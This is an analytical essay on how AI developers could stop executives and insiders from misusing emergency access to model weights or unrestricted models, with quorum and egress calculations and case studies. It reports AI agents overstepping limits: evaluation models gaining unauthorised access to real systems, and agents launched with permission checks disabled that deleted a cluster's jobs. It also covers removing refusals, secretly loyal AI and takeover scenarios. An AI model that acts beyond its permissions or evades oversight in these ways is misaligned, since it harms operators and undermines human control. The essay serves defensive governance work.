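Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a February 2026 rewrite, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, and to watch for concerning behaviour by insiders once AI can automate much of AI research. The industry recommendations for that stage go further, and version 3.4 repeats them verbatim. Under these recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal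 levels of access" wouldn't be significantly enabled to cause catastrophic harm. This would probably require controls or monitoring to keep staff, "up to and including the company's CEO" and its most privileged technical employees, from getting round an internal usage policy.

The recommendations also require developers to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and for unauthorised modification of models, which would include fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals. They therefore cover most of what an executive might do with emergency access, but they are only advice. Anthropic says it can't commit unilaterally to following the industry-wide recommendations.

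Anthropic does make a commitment for the case where it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument along the lines of the recommendations, and will delay development as needed while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic says its systems could plausibly reach that level of automation as soon as early 2027. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, so the CEO would help judge whether the controls on the CEO are good enough.

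According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier AI developer, including itself, currently meets the higher standard of defending against them.

### The gap that Anthropic disclosed

The largest access-control failure in the August report involved classifiers, not weights. From May 2025 to April 2026, all traffic from the outside contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. ai.rud.is reports that this traffic included about 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people, whom only the contracting firms had vetted. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of what they would have flagged, so there were no warnings to review.

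Anthropic later ran a different classifier over the transcripts it had kept. The classifier flagged 62 that weren't part of deliberate safety testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company could do this check only because it happened to have the transcripts.

Nobody appears to have used this setting as emergency access, but it shows that a bypass with no alarm, time limit or review can stay open for months, in this case about eleven. A setting that disables a safeguard should never be able to disable the record of its own use, and it should expire unless someone renews it.

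In a second failure involving contractors, in April 2026, a few of them exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. That model was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights.

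A third incident was closer to the training systems. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it wasn't logging this employee's use of AI and has no record that could confirm this.

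The company discovered the agents because of the deletion. If one of them had copied a file or started a small training job instead, there might have been no obvious damage to investigate. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters. The central records are meant to solve this problem by January 2027.

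### How much an egress limit lets out

Weights are large, and an egress limit uses this against anyone trying to take them. If *r* is the highest rate at which data can leave the network, in bits per second, and *t* is the length of the access window in seconds, the most that can leave is

*D* = *r* × *t* / 8 bytes.

At 10 megabits per second, a four-hour window (14,400 seconds) lets out 144,000 megabits, or 18 GB. That is 1.8% of a model whose weights take up 1 TB. The rate matters a great deal:

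| Egress limit | Leaves in four hours | Share of a 1 TB model | Time to copy all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 18 GB | 1.8% | 9.3 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 180 GB | 18% | 22 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.8 TB | All of it | 2.2 hours |

At the lowest rate, copying the whole model would take 56 four-hour windows, so the company would have days rather than minutes to respond to an alarm. It still has to add up the data that leaves in different windows, because a reviewer who looks at each window separately might see only small transfers. The same 18 GB would also be a larger share of a smaller model, such as 18% of a 100 GB model.

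These rates and sizes are illustrative. In May 2025, Anthropic called its egress controls preliminary and experimental, and did not publish a rate or the size of its models. It expected to eventually lower the limits enough that taking the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. Setting up the controls had already helped it understand how data was leaving its internal systems.

A strict limit also slows ordinary work. A company that needs to send a 1 TB model to a new data centre can't wait nine days, so it needs an approved faster route. Anyone who can add a destination to that route can bypass the limit without changing it. Requests to add destinations are likely to be common at a growing developer. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers with uneven security.

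The calculation doesn't apply to anyone who can raise the limit. If a network administrator's emergency powers include changing *r*, then *D* has no useful upper bound. Changes to *r* should require approval from people who can't read the weights, so that no one person controls both the limit and access to the weights.

An egress limit also has no effect inside the protected network, where someone could still copy the weights to another storage area or fine-tune them. It does little to restrict use of the model either, because text takes up little space. At about six bytes a word, 18 GB holds 3 billion words of answers.

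### Models that already lack safeguards

An executive who wanted a model without its refusals might be able to use one the company had already made for safety testing. Developers have to test a model without its refusal training to find out what someone could do by misusing it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required this in full assessments, on the assumption that someone might jailbreak the model or steal its weights. At a minimum, testers had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. A company that runs such tests has made an unrestricted variant, and it may well keep it for later comparisons.

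Some safeguards are separate from a model's weights. ai.rud.is reports that two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader classifiers around it. In such cases, changing a setting can remove a safeguard without any training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company has intentionally run its models without cyber safeguards in evaluations. In several of those tests, the models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions on the internet. Removing safeguards can therefore be dangerous even when everyone involved has a legitimate purpose.

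A developer's most capable model may be one that customers never see. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Nobody outside the company could notice unusual use of such a model.

Controls on training jobs and exports are not enough, because someone with permission to send questions to an unrestricted variant can use it without ever reading its weights. The two-party control that Anthropic has described covers the weights. A developer should keep a list of its unrestricted variants, with an owner and a deletion date for each. It should also require a second person's approval to use them and log every question and answer.

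The developer can also exclude models without refusals from emergency access entirely, because restoring a failed service never requires one. Evaluators who urgently need one to investigate a newly discovered danger should already have permission through the normal route.

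## When the person invoking the emergency is an executive

Most of the controls described so far depend on an employee who approves a request, answers an alarm or reviews the access afterwards, and that employee may report to the executive who invoked the emergency. Some executives hold the emergency credential themselves, and others can instruct a custodian who holds it. An executive may also have the authority to declare an emergency, or to direct the people who receive the alarm and conduct the review. Few executives have all of these powers, but each power weakens a different part of the procedure.

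### Four powers

An executive who holds the credential can open emergency access without anyone's approval. The sign-in still triggers an alert, which someone has to review afterward, as they would for an engineer. But if the account can also change the logs or the alert rule, the executive may be able to escape review with the credential alone.

An executive who has no credential can tell a custodian to use her credential. This weakens the quorum, because custodians who are supposed to decide separately are now carrying out one person's decision. The log shows only the custodian's name. If she explains that her boss told her to open the access, a lenient reviewer may accept that. But the reviewer still needs evidence of an emergency, because an order shows only that somebody wanted the access. If the order was oral, the review reaches the executive late or not at all, because the reviewer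 depends on the custodian to name him.

An executive who declares an emergency weakens the test for whether emergency access was used properly. The person who receives the alert compares it with the list of declared incidents, and the reviewer later does much the same. If the executive put the incident on the list, both comparisons come out in his favour, so even a review that takes place on time may rely on a standard supplied by the person under review. The review may also come late, because a busy company might postpone reviews until the emergency is over, and the executive may decide when it ends.

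The power to direct the people who respond is the most damaging. An executive who has it can tell the security team that an alert is expected. He can cancel the review, or control it by choosing the reviewer, narrowing the questions or moving a persistent investigator to other work. Even if he doesn't interfere, a reviewer who knows he sets her pay may decide that the evidence is unclear.

The person best placed to misuse emergency access may not be the chief executive. A chief executive may be unable to sign in to a production system but can give orders to everyone who can. A head of security might hold one of the keys, run the on-call team and appoint the reviewers. Rules that single out the chief executive could therefore miss someone in that position.

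### A quorum under pressure

In the earlier example, each custodian had a 0.1 probability of complying with an improper request, so a request to a 3-of-5 quorum succeeded less than 1% of the time. Suppose instead that the request comes from an executive who can dismiss all five custodians, and that each one's probability of complying rises to 0.5. The request then succeeds half the time.

| Each custodian's chance of complying | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
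|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 19% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 92% | 59% |

The increase is steep because a quorum works by multiplying small probabilities. If each custodian has a small chance *p* of complying, a 3-of-5 request succeeds with a probability of roughly 10*p*³, because there are ten ways to choose three custodians out of five and all three have to agree. In the example, a fivefold rise in *p* raises the success rate 58-fold.

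If the executive is a custodian too, he needs only two of the other four, and his chance rises to 69%.

A larger quorum has limited value because it also blocks access in more real emergencies. Requiring four of the five custodians lowers an executive's chance of getting access through pressure from 50% to 19%. But if each custodian is reachable with probability 0.8, as in the earlier example, the company would fail to open access in about a quarter of real emergencies. If all five were required, it would fail in two-thirds of them.

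Custodians who refuse can also report the request. Suppose the executive asks them one at a time, and half of those who refuse also report him to someone he doesn't control. His chance of collecting three agreements before anyone reports him is about 27%. If everyone who refuses reports him, the first three custodians all have to agree, and the chance drops to 12.5%. These figures assume that the custodians have someone independent to report to. If they can only report to the head of security, and the head of security made the request, the chance goes back to 50%.

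The probability of 0.5 is only illustrative. It would be too high for custodians with secure jobs and a clear rule to cite, and perhaps too low for a small group of early employees who owe their wealth to the founder.

### Management override

Auditors have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. They call it management override, when senior managers set aside controls that otherwise work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of US-listed companies, explains in *AS 2401* that managers are often in a position to manipulate the accounts, directly or indirectly, and that they can order employees to commit fraud or ask for their help.

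Under PCAOB's *AS 2110*, auditors should include management override among the fraud risks they identify, even if they have no reason to suspect anyone. A note adds that controls on override may be particularly important at smaller companies, where senior managers are more involved in carrying out the company's controls. The same may be true of a young AI developer whose founders still do technical work.

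The PCAOB says managers can override controls in unpredictable ways, so it requires auditors to look for evidence that they have. Auditors test accounting entries, review past estimates for signs of bias, and assess whether large, unusual transactions had a genuine business purpose. Suspicious entries often come from someone who doesn't normally make them, or have little or no explanation. Someone reviewing emergency access to model weights could start with similar signs, such as a login by an executive who never otherwise uses the system. If auditors find fraud by senior managers, they must report it directly to the board's audit committee.

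An audit can miss misconduct. The PCAOB warns that auditors rarely authenticate documents, and that people who collude can give them false evidence that controls were working. A reviewer of emergency access who relies on an executive's account of an incident, backed by two subordinates, could be misled in the same way.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). Its members investigated the cases between January 2024 and September 2025, and they named an override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of them. Only a lack of controls was more common, at 33%.

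| Position of the main perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Override was about equally common at every rank, at 19% or 20%, so executives were no more likely than clerks to have bypassed an existing control. But their frauds cost more than nine times as much and lasted almost three times as long. Part of the difference surely comes from the larger sums that executives handle. In ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* (2024), Andi McNeal, an ACFE vice president, also points to executives' knowledge of the business and its weak points. In cases involving owners and executives, investigators blamed a poor tone at the top as often as override.

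The figures cover only cases that someone detected and a fraud examiner investigated. They wouldn't include an executive who shut down a review, so they could understate how much rank helps.

The same data cast doubt on the idea that needing accomplices protects a company. Of ACFE's cases, 49% involved two or more people and 31% involved three or more. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more. Some accomplices were suppliers or customers, who couldn't have approved a request for emergency access, so the share involving three insiders is below 31%. Still, people can evidently be recruited for an improper scheme.

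Some evidence also supports the assumption that pressure makes custodians more likely to comply. The PCAOB notes that otherwise honest people can commit fraud in an environment that puts enough pressure on them. Of the behavioural warning signs that ACFE tracks, excessive pressure from within the organisation was present in the cases with the highest median loss, $532,000. Neither source measures how often employees obey an improper order, so neither can be used to check the 0.5 figure.

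### FTX

Executives can order exemptions from technical limits, as happened at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's software normally kept customers from withdrawing more than they had and automatically sold their holdings if their losses grew too large. Alameda Research, a trading firm mostly owned by FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was exempt from both.

Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified in October 2023 that he and Nishad Singh, another senior engineer, had changed the code at Bankman-Fried's direction so that Alameda's balance could fall below zero. Alameda also had a credit line that eventually reached $65 billion. It used these privileges to withdraw billions of dollars of other customers' money.

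Wang had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so he had a reason to blame Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried testified that he wanted to protect Alameda from being sold off by mistake, and that he didn't know at the time how the engineers had set up that protection. The jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

Alameda's exemption had none of the safeguards of break-glass access, though its purpose, protecting an important trading firm from a software error, sounds reasonable. It set off no alarm when Alameda used it, nobody independent reviewed it, and it never expired. It lasted from 2019 until the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

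The executive didn't need a credential of his own because he could instruct others to make the change. Requiring one engineer to write the change and another to approve it would have made no difference, because two senior engineers already knew about it and went along. The code survived as evidence, and prosecutors showed it to the jury almost a year after the customers' money was gone.

### Unapproved changes at AI companies

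The AI cases closest to this problem are less serious, and none has been shown to involve an executive misusing emergency access. Two happened in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Both involved the system prompt for its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. Changing it is much easier than fine-tuning the model and leaves the weights unchanged.

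In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this and explained that an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He wrote that xAI had reversed the change and that he wished the employee had talked to him first, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog.

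On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and stopped within hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's statement, issued more than a day later, which blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. xAI said that the change broke its internal policies and that it had investigated thoroughly. Someone had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes.

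xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without a review, to publish its prompts, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't say what had happened to the people involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes.

Both changes involved subjects close to Musk, which led to speculation about who had wanted them. xAI attributed the February change to an employee and did not implicate an executive in its explanation of either change. The cases are evidence that one person could change a widely used product without approval, but not that the person was senior.

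In both cases, xAI investigated itself. If an executive had ordered a change, the investigators would have worked for him, and the company could have issued much the same statement. This limits how much an outsider can learn from the statement, though it is no reason to disbelieve xAI.

Users noticed both changes because Grok's answers were public. The public wouldn't see answers from a private copy of a model, or from an unrestricted variant that only a few people use, and publishing the prompts wouldn't help anyone detect either one.

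xAI's promised review also has a limit. In July 2025, the company removed another directive from the prompt after Grok had posted antisemitic content, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Requiring a review keeps out changes that nobody approved, but it can't keep out a bad instruction that the reviewers or their bosses want.

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of powerful models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with the then unreleased GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. He later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board hadn't reviewed them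 beforehand.

Microsoft ran these tests, so they don't show an OpenAI executive overriding OpenAI's own controls. Shaw confirmed the tests without describing an emergency or saying who had authorised them. The case is still relevant to executives because the board's approval seems to have been a procedural requirement that no technical control enforced. Microsoft had a working copy of the model and could run it whether or not the board had met. A requirement like this works only if people remember to ask for approval and senior people are willing to wait for it.

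### Who may declare an emergency

Some emergencies are easy to verify. If the sign-in service is down, several engineers can confirm it within minutes, and the executive's opinion hardly matters. An executive has more influence when deciding whether there is an emergency takes judgement, as with a suspected spy in the company, a threat to national security or a rival about to do something reckless. The evidence may be secret, and the executive may be one of the few people who have seen it.

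The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. But in an extreme emergency, Anthropic (2023) wrote, "we could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI itself would help with the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities and make its case to the public as far as possible.

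This clause would have changed the rules that access permissions are meant to enforce. It gave nobody permission to sign in to anything, so it wasn't break-glass access. It had safeguards that an ordinary emergency procedure lacks. Outsiders would have heard about the emergency before the company acted, and the public would probably have heard something too. The clause came under a rule that the board of directors must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another Anthropic governing body. The natural reading is that an emergency loosening needed the same approval, though the text doesn't say so explicitly.

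The clause also didn't specify who would decide that the emergency existed, how long the loosening would last, or who would review the decision later. A company could consult a government without obtaining its consent. An AI company's leaders are badly placed to judge whether a rival is dangerously reckless, because they compete with that rival and would benefit from looser rules. They might sincerely believe in an emergency that a neutral person would doubt.

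The clause was later changed, and version 2.2 covered a similar situation in a footnote. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the overall risk. It would then acknowledge that risk and press the US government to act. This condition is looser than the one in 2023, since the other developer needn't be a rogue state and the catastrophe needn't be imminent. The rewrite of February 2026 narrowed the commitment to delay development. Anthropic has had less need of an emergency exception since then, because the rule itself now makes allowances for competition.

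Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would also immediately lock down access to a model's weights if the model turned out during training to be more dangerous than the company was prepared for. It would then convene a group including the chief executive and the head of information security to decide whether to delete the weights.

A company can let any one executive declare an emergency that only stops work or restricts access, but it shouldn't let anyone declare one that widens their own access. A mistaken lockdown, like a mistaken stop to a training job, wastes time but is easy to reverse. An executive who wrongly loosens the rules may cause harm that nobody can undo, and also benefits from the mistake.

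### Could an executive do it?

The most developed version of this worry is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper argues that a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a country using AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. It lists the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to try.

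Forethought points out that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI systems that obey one person could replace them. A company's leader could also have its AI systems train their successors to be secretly loyal to him. Or he could keep the most capable systems for himself, which Forethought suggests he might justify on grounds of security or productivity. Emergency access is a concern here because a security crisis is an ideal reason to restrict a model to a few people and suspend the usual checks on them.

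Forethought recommends that developers make their security "robust against senior executives", so that nobody can secretly alter a model's loyalties or gain unauthorised access to a model that lacks safeguards. It admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a fictional scenario in which a chief executive takes power with the help of secretly loyal AI.

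An executive probably could not do anything of the kind through emergency access today. Executives rarely need to sign in to production systems, and a company that grants access only for a stated task has no reason to give them permission. Even with permission, they may need a second person's authorization, as Anthropic requires for the weights. Few chief executives could repair a storage cluster or run a large training job themselves.

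An executive who wanted to fine-tune a large model to remove its refusals would need skilled staff to prepare the data, find the chips and make the result work. These people can easily find another job, so they have less to fear from refusing than most employees do. They can also resign and explain why. A chief executive caught training a private model might lose the researchers on whom the company's value depends.

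An executive who abuses emergency access runs a real risk of being reported. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Even so, executives' frauds lasted a median of 23 months. Detection at that pace can stop a long-running theft, but copying a model's weights takes only hours or days, so a tip a year later might get the culprit punished without recovering the copy.

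An executive may also not need emergency access. He could approve an unrestricted model variant as ordinary safety research, give a trusted colleague permission to use it, or change the policy. Any of these might go through the normal approval process. This is a strong objection to treating break-glass access as the main danger, but it does little to reduce concern about executives. The emergency route would mainly appeal to someone who expected the normal approvers to refuse or wanted to act before they could meet.

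The case for relying on staff to report abuse gets weaker as AI agents take over their work. If *n* people have to know about a scheme and each independently reports it with probability *q*, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 0.1, a scheme that needs 20 people stays secret about 12% of the time. If agents can prepare the data and run the training, so that only three people need to know, that rises to 73%. These figures are rough because people who work together don't decide independently, but replacing staff with agents still leaves fewer insiders who could expose the scheme.

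The AI Futures Project is less sure that a smaller plot is safer for the plotter. In a note on its scenario, it suggests that a small group might be more likely to succeed than one person, partly because bringing more people into the plot leaves fewer potential whistleblowers. But it adds that powerful AI may remove most of the need for human allies. The Anthropic incident in which one employee's agents deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster is a small, accidental example of how much one person could do with AI.

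Agents may also be worse than people at resisting an improper order. They don't resign, and most have no way to contact a journalist or a regulator. Forethought imagines a company that trains an AI system to replace senior engineers and to follow any instruction that isn't illegal. Some engineers want further ethical limits, but managers win the argument by saying these would harm productivity. Forethought recommends training agents to refuse to help anyone bypass security, but this would protect a developer only as long as the executive couldn't use an unrestricted variant.

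However, an agent that can do the work of 20 engineers still can't read the weights unless someone gives it permission. If access requires approval from two people who don't answer to the executive, he needs them however capable his agents are. He no longer needs them if the company lets agents approve requests or lets him appoint the approvers.

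## Controls that an executive cannot switch off alone

A control can constrain an executive only if it depends on someone he can't dismiss or a machine he can't reconfigure. He might hold the emergency credential, instruct a custodian, declare the emergency or direct the people who respond. No single control removes all four powers, so a developer has to combine several. The main drawback is slower recovery, but the company can largely limit the delay to actions that are rarely urgent.

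### Systems with no human entry

One way to prevent misuse of a login is to build servers that nobody can log in to. AWS says it has done this with Nitro, the hardware and software beneath the virtual machines it rents out. It says its staff can't log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of a customer's machine, and that they maintain the servers through a fixed set of logged commands, none of which reaches customer data. NCC Group, a security firm that AWS hired, reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps in the design that would undermine these claims. The review covered the architecture, so it is weaker evidence that every running server matches the design.

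Nitro protects AWS's customers from AWS, but when an AI developer rents these machines, its own administrators can still log in to them, so Nitro alone does not limit the developer's executives. With attestation, a server sends a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and a key service releases a decryption key only if the fingerprint is on an approved list. A developer could restrict its own administrators by keeping its weights encrypted and releasing the key only to servers whose software gives nobody command-line access.

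Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from iPhones and other devices, is the closest published example. When Apple introduced it in 2024, it said its own engineers would have no privileged access, even during a severe outage. The servers have no remote command line and send out only the types of log data Apple specified in advance. Users' devices send data only to servers running software listed in a public log that Apple can add to but not edit. Outside researchers can download and inspect that software, and Apple pays rewards for finding flaws. They still have to trust Apple's hardware, although Apple says an unaffiliated observer monitors part of its checks on the servers.

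Apple designed this to protect users' data, but the same method would protect model weights from an executive who holds a credential or can command someone who does, because neither person's login would give access to the weights. In an outage, engineers can't inspect a faulty server directly. They have to work from the logs they chose beforehand and replace the server if those aren't enough.

The main weakness is that a new software version could include a backdoor. Apple's public log is meant to expose such a change. An AI developer might not want to publish its software, but it could require an outside party's signature before the key service accepts a new version. Without that requirement, anyone who controls the list of approved versions could add one that gives them access to the weights.

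In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the matching physical security. These steps are progress, but they don't show that people can no longer access its weights.

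### Emergency rights that exclude training and export

A company can limit emergency access to restarts, rollbacks and stops, and give no emergency role permission to train a model or export its weights. An executive then can't gain either permission by declaring an emergency, even a genuine one.

Leaving training and export permissions out of emergency roles does little to hinder repairs during an outage, since repairs rarely involve either. But an administrator who can repair the permission system can often add permissions to those roles, and an executive may be able to order her to do so. The company should therefore require outside approval for any change that adds training or export to an emergency role. This requirement has to cover the top administrator account too, because that account could otherwise be used to get around it.

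### A key share outside the management line

A company may occasionally have a good reason to export model weights, so exports need a separate rule. The company can encrypt the stored weights and divide the key so that employees can't decrypt them without outsiders who don't take orders from the executive, such as a law firm, a security company or a nonprofit.

Ordinary secret sharing treats all custodians alike, so three employees could still satisfy a 3-of-7 quorum. To require both groups, the company splits the key *K* into two parts. It picks a random number *A* and sets

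*B* = *K* − *A*,

using the same wrap-round arithmetic as ordinary secret sharing. Neither part reveals anything about *K* alone. The company then shares *A* among the employees and *B* among the outsiders, each with its own quorum.

Take the earlier figures for employees: a 0.8 chance of being reachable and, under an executive's pressure, a 0.5 chance of complying with an improper request. If outsiders are as reachable but comply with probability only 0.1, and everyone decides independently, the results are:

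| Quorum | Access opens in a real emergency | Improper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 employees | 94% | 50% |
| 2-of-4 employees and 1-of-3 outsiders | 97% | 19% |
| 2-of-4 employees and 2-of-3 outsiders | 87% | 1.9% |

Adding one outsider to a smaller group of employees improves both figures. Requiring two outsiders makes misuse much harder but blocks about one real emergency in eight. That would be too many for repairing a sign-in service but probably acceptable for exporting weights. The figures depend on the outsiders' independence. If the executive can take away most of their income and their probability of complying also rises to 0.5, the 1.9% in the last row becomes 34%.

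The arrangement reduces an executive's power over custodians but does not remove it, and it does not protect weights that are already decrypted. A model's weights must be decrypted in a server's memory while it answers questions, so a key share protects only the stored copy, and attestation has to protect the running model.

Threshold decryption removes the risk that someone keeps a copy of the rebuilt key. Each custodian uses their share of the key to compute a partial decryption, and these combine to unlock the file without anyone assembling the key.

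### A compulsory delay with notice

For actions that aren't urgent, the system can accept a request, notify a fixed list of people, and then wait. Anyone on the list can stop the request before the delay ends, so an executive cannot act before others can respond.

For an alarm to prevent harm, delivery (*d*) and response (*r*) must together take less time than the harmful act (*h*). A delay of length *T* changes this condition to

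*d* + *r* < *T* + *h*.

With *T* at 24 hours, a board member who reads the notice the next morning can still stop a seven-minute copy.

Banks fit time locks to vaults for a similar reason. If a manager can't open the vault before morning, robbers can't force him to, so they have less reason to threaten him.

The delay is a problem when a request is urgent, so a company will want a faster route. An executive will want to use that route, and if he can do so just by calling a request urgent, the delay protects nothing. The faster route should therefore need more approvals than the slow one, including some from outsiders. Board members may also stop reading notices if they get too many, so the delay should cover only actions such as exports and changes to the list of approved destinations.

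### Alarms that reach someone outside

An alert to an outside monitor helps only if the system sends it as soon as someone uses emergency access. If the security team reviews alerts before forwarding them, an executive who directs the team can stop one by saying the access was expected. The system should immediately send the same signed record to the security desk, a board committee and the outside monitor.

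The monitor also needs to know when records stop arriving. The system can send a short signed message every five minutes, and the monitor can phone the company if one is missing. This fixes the problem that a broken alarm on an unused account looks the same as a working one. To make deletions visible, each record can include a fingerprint of the one before it:

*f*ᵢ = *H*(record *i*, *f*ᵢ₋₁),

where *H* is a function that turns any data into a short code and gives a different code if the data changes. If someone alters an old record, its fingerprint and all the later ones change, and the monitor's last copy no longer matches.

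Sending emergency-access alerts directly to an outside monitor prevents an executive from suppressing them. It doesn't delay access during an outage, because nobody has to wait for the monitor to respond. But the monitor receives only what the company's systems send, and administrators who control those systems might prevent an event from being recorded. The alert should therefore come from the key service or the storage hardware rather than from software that the same administrators manage.

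The recipient also has to be able to act. A board committee that meets four times a year won't stop a copy in progress. The outside monitor needs a written right to suspend an export, a contact on the board who answers at night, and enough technical knowledge to recognise a strange request.

### Encryption that reveals emergency use

Cryptographers have tried to make emergency decryption impossible to hide. In *Break-glass Encryption* (2019), Alessandra Scafuro considered a user who stores encrypted files with a cloud company and then loses her key. Scafuro's scheme allows the encryption to be broken exactly once in an emergency, without a trusted third party. If the user requests the break, the company learns nothing about the files. If the company breaks the encryption without her permission, she can detect and prove it.

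If an AI developer used Scafuro's construction, the board could take the place of the user. An executive who had the weights decrypted would leave proof that he couldn't explain away as a logging fault. But the construction needs tamper-resistant hardware tokens, and Scafuro presented it as a feasibility result and acknowledged that it was impractical.

Mark Ryan proposed a simpler scheme in *Making Decryption Accountable* (2017). A tamper-resistant device holds the key and stores a fingerprint of a log. The device decrypts only after receiving proof that the request is in the log and that the log extends the version it last checked. If anyone later removes the request from the log, the fingerprints will no longer match. Someone still has to check the device's current fingerprint against the log that everyone else sees, because a dishonest operator could give the device a private version.

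*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) presents designs that let police read encrypted messages under a warrant, but not secretly. This was comparatively manageable for messages sent after the warrant, but reading earlier ones required a much more powerful form of encryption, for which no practical version exists.

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that building special access into encrypted systems makes them more complex and creates valuable targets for thieves. They were objecting to government access to everybody's communications. A company has a better case for emergency decryption of its own files, but building it in still adds complexity. In *SoK* (2024), a survey of how people sign in to encrypted services and recover their accounts, Blessing, Anderson and colleagues write that making recovery easier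 for users unavoidably makes it easier for attackers.

For weights, the more serious problem is that detection comes after decryption, when someone may already have a copy. A device like Ryan's is therefore most useful when access first requires a quorum and a delay, so that the device serves as a record of who opened the weights and not as the only obstacle.

### Staff reports and the board

All of these controls depend on someone hearing about attempts to get round them, and employees will usually know first. Under version 3.4 of its scaling policy, Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

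The policy has no matching rule for a report about the CEO. An employee could choose the recipient she trusts more, but both recipients may work for the CEO. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of any found to be substantiated and material to safety. This process is too slow for an export in progress, and it relies on executives to investigate first. Letting staff report the CEO directly to a board member would be an easy improvement.

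Anthropic also promises to protect people who report concerns from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees receive its unredacted risk reports, so many informed people would read any false statement about security in them.

A board, which has authority over the CEO, can also approve actions itself. A rule that exports need one director's consent would stop the CEO from authorising them alone. However, directors are slow to reach and may know little about the systems, and a founder with enough votes can replace them. Even an independent board may find its authority hard to use. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Directors who remember this may hesitate to challenge a popular CEO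 who says an export was necessary.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access". These evaluators could notice an unexplained training job or hear about it from the engineers.

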